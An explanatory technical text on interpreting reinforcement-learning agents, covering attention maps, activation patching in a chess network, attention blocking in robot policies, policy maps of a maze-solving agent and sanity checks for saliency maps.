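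Plotting the length of $A_j v_j$ instead of $A_j$ accounts for the length of the value vector $v_j$. But even a long $A_j v_j$ may not affect the action probabilities, because later layers may not use its direction or may turn it into an equal shift of all the logits.

After the first layer, a position also contains information from other parts of the input. Suppose the paddle's position draws heavily on the ball's position in the first layer. In the second layer, the output could put a weight of 0.9 on the paddle's position and none on the ball's and still receive the ball's location. The second layer's map would show a bright paddle and a dark ball. Convolutional or recurrent layers that process the frame before attention also mix information across positions.

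In a transformer, some information bypasses attention through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In the network of Esslinger and colleagues, the newest observation reaches the action values through these connections even if its attention weight is zero. The feed-forward networks also alter the result, and they have no attention weights to plot.

Researchers often average the attention maps of all heads into one map. If one head puts all its weight on the ball and another puts all its weight on the opponent's paddle, the average is 0.5 for each, the same as if both heads had divided their weight evenly between the two. The average also counts every head equally, so a head that determines the move counts no more than one whose output the next matrix multiplies by almost zero.

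### Agents with an attention bottleneck

An agent's designers can close some of these gaps by forcing everything the agent sees through a single attention step. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did this for Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Convolutional and recurrent layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key and a value vector, and both include a code for the cell's location. Each of four attention heads then uses a query, drawn from the agent's memory of the previous step, to reduce the whole grid to one weighted sum of 184 numbers. The recurrent layer that chooses the action receives these four sums, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, but not the grid.

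With this design, a cell's value vector can affect the action within one step only through its weighted share of the four sums, so a cell with zero weight in every head has no effect through that route. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so many cells with small weights might together still affect the action. Mott and colleagues therefore set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest and had the agent play four games 15 times each. Its score was 88% of the original in Breakout (give or take 11 points), 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. These figures are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss of a fifth in Breakout.

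The guarantee applies to grid cells, not screen pixels. Based on the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each cell draws on up to 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame. The recurrent layer also passes information to neighbouring cells at every step, so information can cross the whole grid within 26 steps. A bright cell may therefore hold information about something that happened elsewhere on the screen a moment ago. It may also contribute little, for the reasons already given. The agent may still respond to a change in a dark cell. The cell is dark because its key matched the queries poorly, but if an enemy appears there, the key changes and the cell may light up.

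In one test, Mott and colleagues added a fish to the pixels of Seaquest at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The shot could not destroy a fish that existed only in the pixels, so the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to what is on the screen instead of replaying a routine. It is weaker evidence about the attention map, because an agent without attention might have fired as well, and they report no comparison with one. They also made blur maps of a Ms. Pac-Man frame. The policy map matched the attention of one head, and the value map matched the attention of another head, which followed the paths further ahead.

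One advantage of attention maps over blurring is that they can highlight an empty part of the screen. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crosses one of them the agent moves away. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. The name comes from watching the agent play, but an easy way to test it would be to draw a bullet just inside a spot, then just outside it, and see whether the ship moves only in the first case.

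The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) cuts the raw frame into small patches, ranks them by attention and gives its controller only the screen coordinates of the ten highest-ranked patches. No layer mixes the patches before the ranking. The controller never receives the contents of a patch, so changing pixels doesn't change the action at that step as long as the same patches rank highest in the same order. A map of the selected patches correctly shows which locations reach the controller, but a caption such as "the agent recognises the bend" would need other evidence.

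### Transformer policies

Ordinary transformer policies have no such bottleneck. Esslinger and colleagues tested theirs in a grid world where the agent sees only the six cells in front of it and has to find a coloured beacon, remember its colour and go to the matching flag. Their plot shows high attention weights from every observation after the beacon to the one that contained it, and they conclude that the agent has learned which observations are important. The plot omits weights below 0.2, and they did not alter any weights to test the conclusion.

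The agent almost certainly uses the colour, but the best evidence is its success rate, not the plot. It reached the right flag in about 75% of episodes in the larger version of the task, while the agent without memory never got above 50%. The plot suggests what route the information takes. To test the route, one could swap the beacon's colour in the stored observation and check that the agent goes to the other flag, then set the attention weights on that observation to zero and check that its accuracy falls to chance.

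The *Action Q-Transformer* of Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) produces one attention map for the state value and one for each action. In a Breakout frame, the map for "right" is bright to the right of the paddle and the map for "left" is bright to its left. They infer that the agent is aware of where each action leads. In Seaquest, the state-value map highlights the oxygen gauge only when the oxygen has run out, which they take to mean that the agent recognizes the submarine must refill. Both readings are plausible, but Itaya and colleagues didn't test them by changing the frames or the weights. Their network also computes the state value from all 49 positions of its grid, with residual connections around the attention, so the gauge could affect the value even when it is dark on the map. They could have run a simple test by drawing a full gauge over an empty one.

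### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* had already started a dispute about such readings among language-processing researchers in 2019. Jain and Wallace studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them, mostly ones in which a recurrent network processes the words and a single attention layer then combines the results. In one experiment, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and found mostly weak agreement. In another, they kept the trained network but shuffled its attention weights, or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, for example, they could move the weight from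 "waste" to words like "was" without changing the network's classification.

Part of the reason is probably that a recurrent network passes information along the sentence, so the vector at "was" may already contain much of what "waste" contributed. When the value vectors are similar, different weights give similar sums.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced them. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and found that the classifier did almost as well on some of the datasets. Attention contributed little on those datasets, which made them a poor test of whether it explains anything. They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible,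 and partly succeeded. But when they fixed each set of weights inside a simpler model that processes every word separately, the original weights helped that model much more than the deliberately different ones did. The original weights had therefore captured information about which words matter for the task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sets of results show that a large weight doesn't by itself prove that the prediction depends on that word, and that whether it does varies with the network and the task. The remaining disagreement is mainly over the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace saw it as a serious problem that other weights could produce the same prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a prediction can have several valid explanations. Neither paper studied agents, but the test with equal weights is easy to apply to them. If an agent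 scores just as well when every position gets the same weight, its attention map explains very little about its success.

### Disabling heads and swapping activations

A stronger procedure is to intervene on the attention itself and measure the effect on the action. The method is the same as for a saliency map, except that the researcher alters the network instead of the frame. In ablation, the researcher sets one attention weight, or the whole output of one head, to zero. The head may never produce zero normally, so the action can change because the signal is unusual as well as because information is missing. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying in the head's output from a run on a slightly different input, so the replacement is at least a value the network computes.

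Both procedures need controls, such as disabling other heads, to show that the effect is specific. A null result is weak evidence, because a second head may carry the same information. The usual measure is the change in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a move. A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) is the best-known example. It examines whether the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero works out future moves internally. The engine normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations, but the paper studies the network alone, which picks a move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers of 24 attention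 heads, so it computes about 1.5 million attention weights for every board.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves and a much smaller network doesn't. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6 (move 1), a pawn takes it (move 2) and White mates with a rook on h4 (move 3). To patch activations, they made a copy of each board and altered it slightly so that the winning move no longer works. They chose alterations that the small network hardly responded to, so that simple pattern-matching would be unlikely to explain a difference in the larger network's responses to the two boards.

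Patching one square at a time showed that the landing square of move 3 was unusually important, although no piece had moved there yet. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the landing square of move 1 and the altered square, averaged 0.55.

Patching one head at a time singled out head 12 in layer 12, and its attention map suggested a hypothesis about what the head does. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that sets how much the landing square of move 1 draws on the landing square of move 3. Ablation then tested the hypothesis. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together, as a control for general damage,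 had a much smaller effect.

Another pattern in the maps was tested the same way. The weights of 22 heads looked like knight moves, those of 27 like bishop moves and those of 29 like rook moves. If the network uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after move 3, then stopping them from drawing on the square where that piece lands should hurt performance, but only in the heads that match the piece. Among puzzles that continue beyond move 3, doing this in the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while doing it in heads for other pieces had little effect.

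A simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the landing square of move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. This shows that the activations contain the information, while the evidence that the network uses it comes from the patching and ablation.

A label like "the look-ahead head" fits head 12 only in some positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as move 1, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining selected puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect. Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that head 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first square and move 3 went elsewhere, with an average drop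 of 0.73. When all three moves landed on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. In two other kinds of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect.

Puzzles that the network gets wrong revealed an even more serious limit. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which move ranked first at each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Zeroing the same weight in head 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The network therefore played a different move even though the look-ahead was intact and affected the output.

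In 63.4% of these puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after the last attention layer, then dropped it in the final feed-forward layer, which has no attention to map. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. An ablation can thus confirm that a head affects the logits without showing that the head's computation decides the move. To support a claim about behaviour, the researcher also has to count how often the ablation changes the chosen move.

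### Attention in robot policies

Robot researchers have started to make that kind of measurement on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of positions in two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, and counted how often the simulated robot completed its task. The table gives the success rates over 200 attempts for two of their four sets of tasks. LIBERO-10 has long tasks in varied scenes. LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for every task and changes only the instruction.

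| Attention blocked | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| From actions to images | 0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| From actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Between images and text, before any action | 0% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Both of the last two | 71.5% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a direct route from images to actions, which limits the role of language, and that OpenVLA needs both images and text. Their controls show that blocking attention doesn't in itself harm performance. Removing only the words of the instruction while π0.5 generates its actions lowers performance by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 95.9 for removing the images.

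The LIBERO-Goal figures for π0.5 are an example of mixed positions. When the researchers blocked the actions from attending to the text, the success rate stayed at 96.5%, even though the robot can't know which of the ten tasks to do without the instruction. When they also blocked the earlier exchange between images and text, success fell to 10.5%, about what a robot would get by always doing the same task. The instruction had evidently reached the actions through the image positions. An attention map of the first run would show no weight on the instruction, and could be misread as evidence that the robot ignores it.

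When an agent built on a language model chooses an action, a low attention weight on the user's request doesn't mean that the request had no influence. The model's representations of later text already contain information from earlier text, so the request can affect the action through the text that follows it.

The LIBERO-10 column is a reason to be cautious about the blocking method itself. With both routes blocked, π0.5 succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, more often than with either one blocked alone. Losing information can't explain the increase. More likely, blocking the exchange between images and text put the text positions in a state that never occurred in training, and cutting them off from the actions removed a harmful signal. The 71.5% also shows how little these tasks depend on the instruction, presumably because the task is obvious from most of the scenes.

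Shi and colleagues also compared the models' attention maps with the objects' positions, and tested the policies with edited instructions. The policies located the regions that mattered for handling the objects but often ignored small changes in what the instruction asked for. A map centred on the right cup is therefore weak evidence that the robot understood which cup it was told to pick up.

Results from one robot model may not hold for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that π0.5 and GR00T, which passes language to its actions through separate attention layers, differ in their sensitivity to altered instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the network's representations of directional words also do not match the parts that causally affect its actions. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports anomalies in the attention scores of current robot models.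 It proposes scoring image regions by intervention instead, blurring randomly chosen parts of the camera images and measuring how much the robot's action changes. In its experiments, this score predicted how well a policy would cope with new environments.

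## Mapping a policy over many states

Researchers study how an agent behaves across a whole level by putting it in many states and plotting a number for each. Four kinds of map made this way are easy to confuse because they all look like a floor plan coloured from dark to bright.

### Four maps of one maze

Suppose an agent controls a mouse in a maze with a single fork. The left branch leads to cheese, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The right branch leads to an empty corner. At the fork, the mouse goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. Everywhere else it moves straight ahead, and if it reaches the corner, it stays there for the last 50 steps of the episode.

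| What the map shows | Square just before the cheese | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest action | 1.0 (go to the cheese) | 1.0 (stay) |
| Value, if the agent's estimate is accurate | 10 | 0 |
| Time steps spent there in 100 episodes | about 20 | about 4,000 |
| Probability of getting there at least once | 0.20 | 0.80 |

To make the first map, the researcher draws the maze with the mouse in each free square in turn, runs the network once per drawing and colours the square by the probability of a given action. The agent doesn't have to play. It reaches the square before the cheese in only one episode out of five, but on the map its choice of action there looks just as certain as in the corner.

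If the network has a value output, the same runs also give the second map. This map shows the network's predictions, which can be wrong. For example, an agent that always found cheese near this corner in training might well estimate 9 there when the true value is 0. To check the predictions, one can start the agent from each square many times and average the discounted reward it collects.

The third map normally comes from recorded play. The researcher has to decide whether to count time steps or episodes, because an agent that gets stuck on a square spends many steps there. Recording visits to rarely reached squares also takes many episodes. If the agent reaches a square in 1% of episodes, a recording of 100 episodes misses it 37% of the time.

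For an agent without memory in a game with known rules, the researcher can calculate the visits from the action probabilities instead. If $d_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in square $s$ after $k$ steps, then

$$d_{k+1}(s') = \sum_s d_k(s) \sum_{a:\, s \to s'} \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the inner sum covers the actions that lead from $s$ to $s'$. Adding up $d_k(s)$ over all steps gives the expected time in each square. The fourth map needs a separate calculation for each target square, in which every run stops as soon as it arrives there. The probability that has collected in the target by the end of the episode is the probability of reaching it.

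### Arrows

An action map has to show several probabilities per square. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, combined them into one arrow, which is the agent's average movement from that square:

$$x = \pi(\text{right}) - \pi(\text{left}), \qquad y = \pi(\text{up}) - \pi(\text{down})$$

If the policy's probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.2 for up, 0.05 for down and 0.05 for doing nothing, the arrow is (0.5, 0.15), which points right and slightly up. The mazes have at most 25 by 25 squares including the walls, so a complete map takes fewer than 625 forward passes.

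The averaging loses information, as the same group acknowledged in an earlier blog post (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*). Five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers, but an arrow contains only two. The arrow at the fork in the invented maze is (0.6, 0). An agent that went right with probability 0.6 and otherwise stood still would have the same arrow, but it would never get the cheese. If the agent chose left and right equally often, the arrow would have zero length, as if the agent had stopped. Arrows are therefore least reliable at junctions where two destinations lie in opposite directions, which are often the squares of most interest. Drawing a separate arrow for each direction avoids this problem.

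This network is also easy to map wrongly because it has 15 outputs for only five different actions. Its designers used one architecture for several games. Seven of the outputs make the agent do nothing, two of the four directions have three outputs each, and the other two have one each. Anyone mapping the policy has to add up the probabilities of equivalent outputs first. Otherwise a direction with three outputs at 0.2 each would seem less likely than one with a single output at 0.3.

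### The probability of a path

Arrows show where the agent goes next from each square, but not where it ends up. Mini and colleagues drew another map for that. Their mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path leads from the start $s_0$ to any square $s_t$. Multiplying the probabilities of the actions $a_i$ along it gives the probability that the agent walks straight there. Longer paths have smaller products, so they took the $t$-th root, where $t$ is the number of steps:

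$$\bigl[\pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times \pi(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1})\bigr]^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. If every step has the same probability, the result doesn't depend on the length of the path, which was the purpose of the normalisation. For the starting square, they used the probability of doing nothing.

But the normalisation can hide a decisive junction. Suppose two paths each have ten steps. On the first, the agent makes the right move with probability 0.9 at every step, so it completes the path with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. On the second, it is certain to make the right move at nine steps but does so with probability 0.2 at one junction, so it completes the path with probability 0.20. The geometric means of the step probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, so the two squares would be almost the same colour on a heatmap, even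 though the agent usually takes a wrong turning on the way to the second.

The problem gets worse further along the corridor. If the corridor continues after the junction for 20 more steps that the agent is certain to take, the square at its end has a geometric mean of 0.95. The agent reaches that square no more often than it enters the corridor, yet the map gets brighter with every step into a branch that the agent usually avoids.

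The normalised figure is also not the probability of reaching the square. At each step of a ten-step path, suppose one agent moves forward with probability 0.7 and otherwise waits, while another moves forward with the same probability and otherwise leaves the path for good. The first will eventually reach the end, and the second will get there less than 3% of the time, but both score 0.7. The plain product doesn't separate these two agents either, since it counts only direct walks, but it does reflect the low probability at the junction. So does the lowest step probability on the path, which is 0.9 for the first path in the example and 0.2 for the second.

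### A network with two destinations

The network that Mini and colleagues mapped comes from Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation is their term for an agent that remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. They trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed within a top-right region of a different size, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with the 5 by 5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, sees the whole maze as a 64 by 64 colour image and has no memory. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, with the agent always starting in the bottom-left corner.

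When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the arrows led to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. In one maze, the mouse headed for the corner from a square only three tiles from the cheese. Turner and colleagues had expected these two destinations, and for a while they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions, which they later called a mistake. In one of the mazes they used most, the arrows converge on a spot well below the corner where there is no cheese. They also warn that they chose the published maps for interest, and that these maps are somewhat unrepresentative because the agent does find the cheese in many test mazes.

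During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 region, so an agent that only went to the corner would often have missed it. The network must therefore have learned something about the cheese as well, and the open question was when the agent would head for the corner and when it would head for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 new mazes. They kept the mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, and dropped those with cheese in the training region. This left 5,239 runs. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line, and when it was far from the decision square,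 whether measured in steps or in a straight line.

The last of these, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is surprising. Reward shrinks with the number of steps, so an agent that simply maximised discounted reward would have no use for straight-line distance in a maze it can see in full. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it, but the evidence is fairly weak. The straight-line distance and the step distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, its coefficient was zero for three and had the opposite sign for one. The evidence for the distance from the cheese to the corner is much stronger. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, and its coefficient was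 negative for all 13 networks.

A reader had warned in the comments on the blog post that correlated features might make even the signs of the coefficients misleading. The warning was justified for a fourth feature listed in the post, the distance from the decision square to the training region. Its sign had puzzled the researchers, and after further analysis they agreed that it was probably a statistical artefact.

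The findings so far come from watching the agent in different mazes, but Mini and colleagues also intervened on the number of steps. They compared two mazes that had the same two straight-line distances but a longer path from the decision square to the cheese in one. In the maze with the longer path, the arrow map showed that the agent was far less likely to turn towards the cheese. An arrow map suits this comparison because it shows the probability of each move at the decision square. A recorded run shows only whether the agent reached the cheese, which also depends on luck along the way.

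### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The arrow maps couldn't show what inside the network leads the agent to the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese, most clearly in channel 55.

A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers used activation patching, replacing the 11 channels' values with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the likeliest action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The 11% suggests that the channels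 also carry a little information about other things. The 40% is hard to judge because an agent already heading for the corner would keep going there wherever the cheese was.

A second measurement looked less impressive. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its location was random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. One of the researchers said he had expected a clearer difference. Averaging probably explains part of this result. In a maze with 100 free squares, a change from 0.9 to 0.1 at one fork moves the average by only 0.8%, even though it sends the agent to a different destination. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues suggested using the policy's long-run distribution over squares, which would combine the action map with a map of how often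 the agent visits each square. The calculation would need a rule for restarting, because an episode in these mazes ends at the cheese.

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the 256 values in channel 55, setting it to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the changed value's position. This worked less well the farther the target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner. In a reply to a commenter, one of the researchers guessed, without having run the statistics, that altering about 11 values would succeed in about 50% of attempts to send the agent to the top left and about 14% of attempts to send it to the bottom right.

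The paper measures success by the normalised path probability, after removing the cheese from the maze. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, altering channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and altering all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are averages of per-step figures, not success rates. On a 20-step path where every step had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to the target in only 0.07% of runs. The average also mixes squares that the agent reaches easily with squares it hardly ever reaches, so it cannot be converted back into a success rate. It is still useful for ranking the interventions on the same mazes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any change to the channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

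### Did they change a goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as part of the agent's representation of a goal. A commenter on the blog post objected that channel 55 might simply encode where the cheese is, in which case changing it would give the agent a false belief without changing its motivation. One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simpler mechanical parts. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a place that normally contains cheese, which includes channel 55. The commenter accepted that changing the encoded location redirects this agent, but doubted that it would give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans.

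Another of the group's experiments supports the commenter's reading. Turner and colleagues recorded the layer's activity at the starting square with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted it at every step, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the effect was specific to this vector. If the vector stood for a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent keener, but adding it had almost no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. This is what one would expect if subtracting it hides the cheese at one location, and in most of their examples the agent did behave as if the cheese weren't there. In at least one maze it didn't, so hiding isn't the full explanation. (Researchers have since used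 the same kind of addition and subtraction to steer language models.)

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, re-examined the maze agent using saliency maps and a few hand-made mazes. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. This could have been a habit of moving up, so they built a maze where the path to the goal led left, and the agent moved left with a probability of 96%. With cheese in the bottom left, the saliency was mostly on the mouse and the top-right region, and the agent moved right with a probability of 69%.

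The saliency map of another maze misled Trim and Grayston. The mouse was equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary, and the area around the cheese was bright, but the agent moved away from the cheese. They suspected that the corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese. If so, the agent should have turned towards the cheese when they placed the mouse in the corner. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%, which counted against the explanation that the saliency map had suggested. The bright area is also compatible with a simpler explanation, in which the cheese attracts the agent but the corner attracts it more. One could test this by removing the cheese and checking whether the probability of moving towards the corner rises. Each of their observations comes from a single maze, so none shows how common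 the behaviour is.

### What a policy map leaves out

A policy map shows what the agent would do in each state, but not which part of the input determines that action. In the mazes of Di Langosco and colleagues, agents that had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape seemed to prefer colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of these mazes and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Two agents could therefore rely on different channels and still have identical maps for every training maze, with differences appearing only when the goal's colour changed.

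Many of the mapped states also never occur in play. The researcher puts the mouse in every square, including those in branches that the agent never enters from its usual start. What the agent would do there doesn't affect its score, and training may have done little to shape it. Arrows in these squares can help predict what the agent would do if something pushed it off its route, but they don't describe how it normally plays. Making arrows fainter in squares the agent rarely visits would show which ones describe normal play. Maps that compare two networks, such as two checkpoints or an altered network and the original, have the same problem, because the largest differences may be in squares that neither agent visits.

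A maze with fixed walls and cheese is unusually easy to map because only the mouse's position varies. In Pong, the state includes the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and the height of each paddle. With 20 values for each of these six variables, there are 64 million states. A flat picture can vary only two of the variables, so the researcher has to fix the other four or average over them. The result depends on that choice, as it did in the earlier Pong example, which held the opponent's paddle at one height.

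Agents with memory cause a different problem, because they have no single action for each state. For the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, the mapmaker has to supply the contents of its memory as well as the frame. Starting every square with a blank memory is easy, but in play the agent has a blank memory only at the start of an episode. The alternative is to record the memories $h$ with which the agent really arrives in a state and average over them:

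$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s, h)$$

An averaged map can show behaviour that the agent never produces. In the beacon task of Esslinger and colleagues, suppose the flags are to the left and right of a junction and the agent always goes to the one that matches the beacon. If both beacon colours are equally common, the averaged map gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and the arrow at the junction has zero length, so the agent looks undecided. Separate maps for each beacon colour would show it always turning towards the matching flag.

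## Checking that the map reflects the trained network

A policy heatmap plots the network's own outputs, but a saliency map requires a further procedure, and some procedures produce a convincing picture even for a network that has learned nothing. Three checks can expose this using only the network and some recorded frames. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which is to replace the learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. The researcher can then delete the most salient pixels and measure the output, and finally compare several saliency methods on the same frames.

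### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the weight test for image classifiers. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, drawing a new map at each stage. By the end, the network had its original architecture but none of its learned weights. They compared each new map with the original using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and two measures of visual similarity.

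Maps made with plain gradients and with Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were given random weights, so these methods passed. Maps made with guided backpropagation, alone or multiplied with Grad-CAM, hardly changed at any stage. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once, a change that is invisible if the scores are plotted without their signs.

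In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An agent has no labels to shuffle, and training one on meaningless rewards would take a new training run. Randomising the weights is therefore the practical test for agents.

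A map can survive randomisation because the architecture alone picks out edges. Take a row of six pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, and a layer in which each unit multiplies three neighbouring pixels by the random weights 1, −3 and 1, adds the results and outputs zero if the sum is negative. In the dark stretch the sum is −0.2 and in the bright stretch it is −1, so those units are off. Only the unit centred on the last dark pixel is on, with a sum of 0.2 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.6. If the network's output is the total over all units, the gradient is 1, −3 and 1 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else. The map shows the edge, although nobody trained the network. (With three positive weights every unit would be on and the map would be flat in the middle, but a real layer has many filters and some of them will pick out the edge.)

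This is a particular danger with Atari games. The background of a Pong frame is flat, so nearly all its edges belong to the ball, the paddles and the score display. An edge detector would highlight the ball and both paddles, which is the map one would hope to get from a competent agent.

Rosynski and colleagues dispute that guided backpropagation works as an edge detector for agents. They observed that the contrast between positive and negative gradients grew stronger the better the agent was trained, which an edge detector could not produce. This counts against the claim that the maps are completely independent of the weights. But they judged the maps by eye, and a map may reflect some of the training and still consist mostly of edges.

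Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on four deep Q-networks in 2021, using 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. They tested five methods that alter the frame, and most passed. The most relevant exception was the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues, which barely changed when Huber's team randomized the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the map far more dependent on the weights.

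The formula suggests why. With $\Delta h$ for the change in the last hidden layer and $W$ for the output weights, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2$. For a network with $n$ actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \sigma^2\, \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

Even with a random output layer, the map shows where the blur disturbed the hidden layer most. The trained network's map may look much the same if its output weights don't favour particular directions in $\Delta h$. The output layer turns the hidden activity into a choice of action, so a map that hardly depends on that layer is poor evidence about the choice.

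The other exception was LIME, but this was probably a false alarm. LIME divides the frame into segments and gives each segment a single score. The borders between segments stay the same whatever the network's weights are, and one of the three similarity measures is sensitive to borders, so it can rate two maps as similar even when their scores differ.

### Objections to the weight test

A map can also look the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted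 the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient. This suggests testing an agent's maps on frames that contain prominent objects the agent has no reason to use.

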